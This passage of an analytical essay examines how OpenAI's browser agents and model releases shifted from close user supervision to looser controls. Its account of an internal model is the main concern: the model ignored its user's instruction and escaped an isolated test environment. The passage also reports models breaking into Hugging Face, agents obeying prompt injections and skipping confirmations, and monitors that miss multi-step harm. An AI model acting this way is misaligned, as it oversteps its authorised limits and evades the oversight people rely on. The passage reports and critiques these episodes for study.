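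### Dots and saved passwords

With Dots, OpenAI moved further away from constant supervision. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and ask for approval before sensitive actions.

OpenAI restricted who could use dots at first. In September it gradually offered them to adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, except Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Companies on the Enterprise plan could try a beta, which was off by default. OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers about nine weeks later, on 2 December.

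On the same day, dots gained the ability to sign in with saved passwords from OpenAI's own password manager, 1Password or the user's phone. With 1Password, the user checks the website's address and approves the login, and OpenAI says that the model never sees the password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so the user doesn't have to approve a login at every visit. In July, the cloud browser did not support password managers.

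Users must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password. This is stricter than a confirmation prompt, which an inattentive user can approve with one click, and it protects better against a bad transfer than watch mode did. But it doesn't cover everything watch mode covered. For example, an agent could make a less dramatic mistake, such as misfiling invoices in a signed-in account, while nobody is watching.

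A new Activity view lets users review each task a dot has done and the steps it took. Xcelcor advises opening it once a week. Users who do may notice a pattern of mistakes, such as appointments on the wrong day, in time to prevent the next one, but they can't recall an email the dot has already sent.

Some of the new controls are also hard to find or use. Xcelcor found no help page for OpenAI's password manager, so it couldn't tell readers how to remove a login saved there. OpenAI hadn't published a list of the websites where dots can sign in, either.

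### The controls side by side

A dash means that OpenAI's documents leave the point open.

| Control | January 2025: Operator | July 2025: ChatGPT agent | July 2026: ChatGPT Work | Late 2026: ChatGPT Work and dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | User takes over the browser | User takes over the browser | Impossible in the cloud browser | Secure form; dots can also use saved passwords after approval |
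| Payments | After confirmation | After confirmation | Impossible in the cloud browser | On some sites, after confirmation |
| Confirmation prompts | Before final steps with outside effects | Before final steps with outside effects | Before consequential actions | Before consequential actions |
| Takeover | Yes | Yes | Not for signing in | Yes; dots require it for the most sensitive actions |
| Watch mode | On email and financial sites | On sensitive sites in the visual browser | – | – |
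| If the user leaves | Pauses on sensitive sites | Pauses on sensitive sites | Continues on public pages | Continues, including on signed-in sites |
| Choice of websites | – | OpenAI blocks some sites | Supported public sites | User chooses to be asked, approve automatically or always allow |
| Connected apps | None | Read-only | Can read and make changes | Can read and make changes |
| Internet access for code | No terminal | Images and certain datasets | – | Open by default in Willison's test |
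| Memory of past chats | – | Off | – | Dots share ChatGPT's memories |

Of these controls, only the confirmation prompt stayed in place throughout, but the wording on which actions require it changed. Operator's instructions named particular actions, including editing data and moving files. The 2026 guides refer to actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. One of OpenAI's sample tasks for the cloud browser is to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software. Operator's instructions would have required confirmation for these edits, but under the newer wording, confirmation depends on whether ChatGPT classifies them as hard to reverse.

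### What evidence did OpenAI give for the changes?

The seven weeks on public pages look like a staged release, since OpenAI began with low-risk tasks and added riskier ones later. In its announcement of the riskier tasks, OpenAI promised that users could "hand off a task and step away", listed new tasks they could request, and described the protection for passwords. The announcement included no results from the first seven weeks, such as how often the browser had opened the wrong site or how many proposed actions users had turned down.

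OpenAI could also have evaluated watch mode by counting how often the agents paused because a user had left, and how often users who stayed stopped the agent from doing something wrong. If users almost never had to step in, that would have been a reasonable argument for letting the agent continue alone, while frequent interventions would have supported keeping watch mode once the cloud browser could sign in. OpenAI may have done this analysis internally, but its guides and release notes don't mention a result.

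The same is true of the other two restrictions. The notes on ChatGPT Work don't explain why OpenAI opened up the network connection, and those on dots present shared memory as a convenience that carries context from one place to another. Better defences against prompt injection may have justified both changes, but OpenAI didn't say so when it introduced the products.

OpenAI sometimes cites usage figures when it loosens a permission. On 14 September 2026, it changed the default for people who connect medical records and fitness data to ChatGPT, so that ChatGPT no longer asks each time before it uses this data. It still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan to someone. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen not to be asked each time.

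This is more than OpenAI offered for any of the changes to its browser agents, and it shows that the company can publish such a number without revealing anything private. But the number measures what people prefer, and people often turn off prompts because they are tired of them, so a high share doesn't show that the prompts were unnecessary. A safety argument would need to compare how often something went wrong for users who turned the prompts off and users who kept them on. The new default also applies to new users who would have preferred to be asked, unless they find and change the setting.

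## Was the older doctrine maturing or being replaced?

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent knowing that it sometimes skipped a confirmation prompt or obeyed a prompt injection, and said it might revisit some safeguards in light of experience. By contrast, it built safeguards against biological weapons first, based on laboratory tests rather than any misuse it had seen.

This could mean that iterative deployment is maturing or that OpenAI is replacing it. A third possibility is that OpenAI has one rule for harms it can learn from and another for harms it can't allow even once.

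### A narrow preview, then a wider release

One can argue that the doctrine was maturing if iterative deployment always meant widening access in steps, testing before each step, and adding protections as the stakes rose, rather than learning everything from users. The two launches roughly fit that description. OpenAI released Operator to a small group of users paying $200 a month. Six months later, it released ChatGPT agent to many more people, with Operator's controls, new limits on the agent's terminal and memory, and the biological safeguards.

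Better evidence comes from ordinary ChatGPT conversations in the same period. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company then scored models' answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones, and used the score as a reward when training GPT-5. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

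OpenAI also began building tests from real use. With ChatGPT agent, it introduced a set of difficult test conversations modelled on production traffic. A year later, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply, and counted how often the new replies broke OpenAI's rules. It forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies.

But these examples all concern what a model writes, and the evidence for agents is weaker. Most of the safeguards that OpenAI added in July 2025 protected against abilities that Operator didn't have, so they may reflect new dangers rather than lessons from Operator. Operator had no terminal, for example, so OpenAI could not have learned how to restrict one from six months of running it. ChatGPT agent also scored no better than the last version of Operator on data theft, where experience with Operator should have helped most.

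### Caution before any harm

The case for replacement begins with a March 2025 statement in which OpenAI wrote that people who expect AI to advance in a sudden leap treat present systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that it had moved on from this view. Four months later, OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards to an agent only slightly more capable than o3, without definitive evidence that the agent was dangerous. If taking precautions before the evidence is definitive belongs to the sudden-leap view, OpenAI had returned to that view.

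But the March text also recommends such caution. Under the heading of proactive risk mitigation, it says that "The best time to act is before risks fully materialize" and that OpenAI tries to prepare safeguards for risks that are not yet causing harm. The Preparedness Framework had set thresholds for release since December 2023, more than a year before Operator. The rule was therefore already old in July 2025, when ChatGPT agent became the first product to trigger it in biology.

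It's also doubtful that the caution was outsized relative to the agent's apparent power, since experts had judged its answers on biology to be close to a specialist's. And if Brundage is right that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, then moving carefully under uncertainty was always compatible with the policy. The argument that the older doctrine was replaced depends on a sharp contrast between the two views, which OpenAI drew in one passage but blurred in the rest of the document.

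Some critics think OpenAI has replaced far too little of the older doctrine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, answered the March text in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. It argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should not build it until they know how to avoid that outcome. In MIRI's view, OpenAI instead treats the same uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and find out.

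OpenAI would presumably reply that theory alone can't predict how future systems will behave, so waiting might not produce the missing knowledge. That is a fair point about today's agents, but it's less persuasive in the case MIRI has in mind, where a system's first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

### One rule for shopping and another for pathogens

On the third reading, OpenAI kept iterative deployment for most harms and never meant it to cover the worst ones. The reasoning is that a developer can learn much more from deployment about common, minor harms than about rare, catastrophic ones. If one grocery order in a hundred goes wrong, ten thousand orders produce about a hundred mistakes to study, and the customers can get their money back. A developer has to prevent a biological attack rather than learn from one, and attacks are so rare that a year without one is almost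 no evidence of how large the risk is. Such a year is 99% likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 and 99.9% likely if it is 1 in 1,000, so it barely helps to distinguish the two, although one risk is ten times the other.

This describes July 2025 well. OpenAI released an agent that asked for confirmation in about 91% of the cases where it should have, but it could release the agent only after its leadership judged the biological safeguards sufficient. The framework's criteria for what it tracks make roughly the same distinction, since they cover severe harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

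AI Lab Watch expects small-scale misuse of models to happen and be noticed before anyone manages it on a large scale. It therefore considers biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes as long as the developer can withdraw the model. If that is right, OpenAI could learn from use even in biology. OpenAI's safeguards partly assume this, because account bans and the bug bounty only work once people are trying to get past them. But someone patiently collecting information for a weapon may leave very few warning signs, so it makes sense to require strong safeguards before release and keep improving them afterwards.

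Prompt injection is harder for the third reading to explain. Once an attacker has read someone's private emails, the loss of privacy is permanent, yet OpenAI treated this danger as one to learn from. The framework covers only very large harms, so in practice OpenAI sorts harms by size as much as by whether they can be undone. A permanent loss to an individual therefore falls under the looser rule.

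### High became an ordinary rating

Over the following year, OpenAI applied the High rating to more and more products and released them with safeguards. If it had returned to the caution of 2019, it would probably have held back the models it considered dangerous.

| Date | Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5's reasoning model | High, as a precaution | – |
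| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | – | High, as a precaution |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High | High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) | High | High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | Critical |

The table leaves out ratings that don't bear on the comparison. GPT-5 came out three weeks after ChatGPT agent. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it explicitly compared its decision with the one it had made about the agent. In February 2026, OpenAI used nearly the same wording about hacking. According to Fortune (2026), the company lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, could fully automate cyberattacks, but took a precautionary approach.

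OpenAI then extended the rating to cheaper and faster models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's first quick-answering model to count as High in both categories. On 6 August 2026, a model with both ratings became the default for free ChatGPT users.

By then the biology rating rested on more than precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, the August models exceeded the scores OpenAI had set as signs of High capability. They did not exceed the scores for Critical capability on either of two tests. The system card for ChatGPT agent did not report how the agent compared with such scores. The newer evidence is better, and it makes the July 2025 decision look early rather than mistaken.

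All this favours the third reading over the second. OpenAI had come to treat High capability as a standing condition for release, which it expected to meet each time. But a condition that never stops a release is only as reliable as the company's judgment of its own safeguards, and outsiders have disputed that judgment.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes one such dispute. When OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity and uses it heavily for internal research, it is supposed to have safeguards against the model acting deceptively. In February, critics said OpenAI had skipped these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only if a model can also operate independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project,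 raised the issue again in July. By then, OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face after working on their own for days, so the exemption no longer seemed to apply.

### Thirteen days of restricted access

The release of GPT-5.6 resembled OpenAI's earlier staged releases, but the government had asked for the narrow start. OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies on 26 June 2026 and released it to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit access while they built a framework for testing new models. It calls this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. The government also approved the participants, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

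OpenAI complied reluctantly. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI accepted the process as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

OpenAI tried to use the delay to learn whether the new safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. It also said it was phasing the release partly because its tests could not capture every way of using the model. Fortune (2026) reported that people would keep attacking the safeguards for two more weeks before the launch.

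Thirteen days with 20 companies is long enough to discover that a filter blocks too much ordinary programming, but too short to learn much about determined attackers, who were not among the invited partners. When OpenAI released the model, it listed the six most important things to know about its safety, and none concerned the partners' findings.

It is unclear who ended the preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from an unnamed source, that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead after government testing. A White House official replied that no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies decide the timing. If the official is right, OpenAI could have widened access earlier and chose to wait, but the preview is better evidence about the administration than about OpenAI's policy if the source is right.

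The wider release offers better evidence. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. It admits that they will interfere with some harmless work, and calls this "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use". Here iterative deployment operates inside the stricter rule, because OpenAI decides before release that strong safeguards are necessary and then uses experience to adjust them. Whether this approach counts as the older doctrine maturing will depend on what OpenAI publishes when it loosens the safeguards.

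### Altman's "Our principles"

In April 2026, between the early High ratings and GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the fullest restatement of its policy since March 2025. In it, Altman presents five principles and puts iterative deployment under the one called resilience. He writes that extremely capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, so society will need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He also writes that as models get better at hacking, people should quickly use them to secure important software. He calls this "an expansion of our long-held strategy of iterative deployment".

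The word "expansion" supports the view that the older doctrine was maturing, as Altman clearly intends. But the expanded policy changes who has to learn. In the March 2025 text, it was mainly the developer, who studies the current system to make the next one safe, though the text also mentioned giving society time to adapt. In Altman's version, society must contend with "each successive level of AI capability" and work out what to do about it.

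Making society's adaptation the goal of iterative deployment makes the policy harder to test. When a developer claims to learn from its releases, outsiders can ask what it learned and what it changed. But almost any release can be said to help society adapt, and a bad outcome may count as a sign that society was unprepared. Altman adds that resilience is not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that the company must still make its systems safe.

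The pathogen example is also hard to reconcile with learning by release. Society can prepare for a dangerous model by stockpiling protective equipment or improving outbreak detection, but it has to do so before anyone who would misuse the model gets access to it. Altman seems to recognise this when he says that OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which means letting users do less.

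Several journalists think the document keeps OpenAI's options open. The Decoder notes that OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course under the principle of adaptability. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* says that shipping a product and learning from it fits awkwardly with the document's emphasis on safety, and that the text gives OpenAI more room for manoeuvre than before. The complaint about room for manoeuvre is only half fair, since a policy of learning has to allow for changes of mind. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. OpenAI could say that watch mode was a product feature and not a principle, but it dropped the mode from its documentation without saying when, how or why it did so.

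### Failures that the tests had missed

The best evidence that OpenAI still learns from use comes from a model that wasn't available to the public. In July 2026 OpenAI described this model, which was trained to work on its own for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring. The model's persistence made it good at hard problems but also led it to take actions nobody had authorised.

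During one evaluation, the user told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark said to post them on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way out of its isolated test environment. Earlier models had given up at that point. In other cases, a series of steps that each looked acceptable led to something no one would have approved, so checking single actions was not enough.

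OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the failures.
- It trained the model to keep instructions in mind during long tasks, because the model had been forgetting them.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention.

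OpenAI concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". In one sense this is plainly right, because limited use revealed a danger that testing had missed, and OpenAI acted on it even though doing so set back some of its own research. This episode follows the policy more closely than anything that happened with Operator or ChatGPT agent.

The July account is weaker support for releasing products to the public. Everyone who took part worked at OpenAI, and the company learned what it needed to without involving any customers. This is close to what Marcus had asked for in 2025, when he complained that OpenAI released products without first testing them in isolation. The account shows that a developer should widen exposure gradually, and that the first and most instructive steps can happen inside the company.

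Mowshowitz disputes OpenAI's reading on different grounds in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. He gives the company a lot of credit for pausing and being candid, but he thinks it treated a symptom of the underlying problem, which is that the model was willing to break its user's restrictions to finish a task. He doubts that forgetfulness was the real cause. The replay showed a monitor catching bad attempts, but one would hope to see a model that rarely makes them. He writes that using iteration to "patch the marginal issue over and over" amounts to "sitting on a time bomb", because a smarter model will eventually find what the monitor misses.

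OpenAI does claim some progress on the cause. It says that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer, and that better results on the new tests went along with safer behaviour in use. It gives no rates for either, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the monitor. This matters for Mowshowitz's argument because building a monitor around past failures teaches OpenAI about this model, while removing the model's tendency to get around its limits would teach it something that might apply to the next one.

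OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same week. According to Nolan, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the stronger unreleased model. OpenAI had written in the GPT-5.6 system card, published earlier that month, that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself in testing. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the stronger model may have done the difficult parts. But the break-in is a warning for the third reading, because a rule that relies on testing to catch the worst dangers before release is only as safe as the tests. Both July episodes involved behaviour that OpenAI's tests had failed to predict.

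### What this means for confirmation prompts

A confirmation prompt checks a single action. Operator's tasks usually had one important step, such as placing an order, which the user could judge on sight. An agent that works for hours may do harm through a combination of steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to cut the cost of storing files online. The agent asks to cancel a backup service, since the originals are safe in the main account. An hour later it asks to delete old files from the main account, saying they are backed up. Each request sounds sensible, so the user approves both and loses the files.

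Perfect confirmation recall would not have helped here, because the agent asked for confirmation every time. A more attentive user would have helped only if they remembered the first request when reading the second. OpenAI's published tests for Operator and ChatGPT agent could not have detected the problem, since they measured only whether the agent asked.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model addresses this by assessing where a whole series of actions is heading. When it pauses a session, the user looks into what happened and can let the model continue. The user still makes decisions, but less often, and about the course of the task rather than single actions. People may be better at this kind of decision, since Claude Code's users rejected the agent's plans far more often than its single actions. The weakness is that the user now depends on the monitor to detect trouble. In the storage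 example, it would have to detect that the agent's reason for the second step was no longer true.

The monitor that OpenAI added with GPT-6 Astra in September works similarly. It probably grew out of the July findings, and if so, OpenAI took about two months to apply a lesson from internal use to a public release.

Asking the user to approve each payment, message or deletion is still worthwhile, because refusing at the last moment can prevent the harm. These prompts may even be needed more than before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports that in coding tasks the model went beyond what its user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

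OpenAI has also moved the rules for these prompts into a written confirmation policy that it supplies with each session. It trains GPT-5.6 to follow that policy, and developers who build on the model can set their own. OpenAI can therefore tighten the rules quickly after an incident without training a new model, but it can also relax them just as quickly, and users may not find out.

### Does commercial pressure explain the timing better?

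A simpler account, which involves no doctrine, is that OpenAI releases products when they are ready to sell, takes precautions that do little harm to its business, and calls the result iterative deployment. This explains a good deal of what OpenAI did. It offered ChatGPT agent to ordinary subscribers although the agent's scores on data theft had not improved. The biology safeguards got in the way of very few of those customers. OpenAI dropped the restrictions that did get in the way, such as having to watch the agent work, without publishing evidence for the change, and it accepted the preview of GPT-5.6 as the quickest route to a full release.

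A sincere believer in iterative deployment would also have done much of this, since the policy recommends releasing early. The two explanations predict different behavior only when caution requires a large sacrifice, and the first clear case of that came in August 2026.

On 7 August OpenAI announced a partial pause in its work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously slowed one of its own models for this reason. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI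 describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that cared only about its next launch would have tried to avoid most of this.

Commercial motives can explain some of it. OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, when another break-in could have driven away customers and led to regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* adds that in July the company had moved the staff responsible for these assessments into several other teams, so no single team now has a full view of the risks. The article cautions that the order of events doesn't prove a connection, and the assessment work continues.

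The pause was also short. On 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presented Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level and the most capable it had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. According to Axios, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework that required a halt at Critical in mid-August, so it was revising its standard in the same few weeks that it was judging Astra against it.

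Critics had already argued that the halt was overdue. Johnson told Nolan that on a plain reading the models that attacked Hugging Face had crossed the Critical line, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought so too. Johnson conceded that the wording leaves room for dispute, because it requires attacks on flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models qualified. Commercial pressure can have the most influence when wording is this vague, since a company that wants to go on can choose the convenient interpretation without breaking its rule.

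Commercial motives therefore explain the history of the user controls better than any doctrine does. They explain less about the gravest harms, where the two-rule reading does better, although OpenAI both writes the rule and decides whether it has been met. Since August, OpenAI has also applied the stricter rule earlier, requiring stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended while it is still in training. Of OpenAI's changes since Operator, this one comes closest to replacing iterative deployment, and the company made it because of a failure it had learned about from experience.
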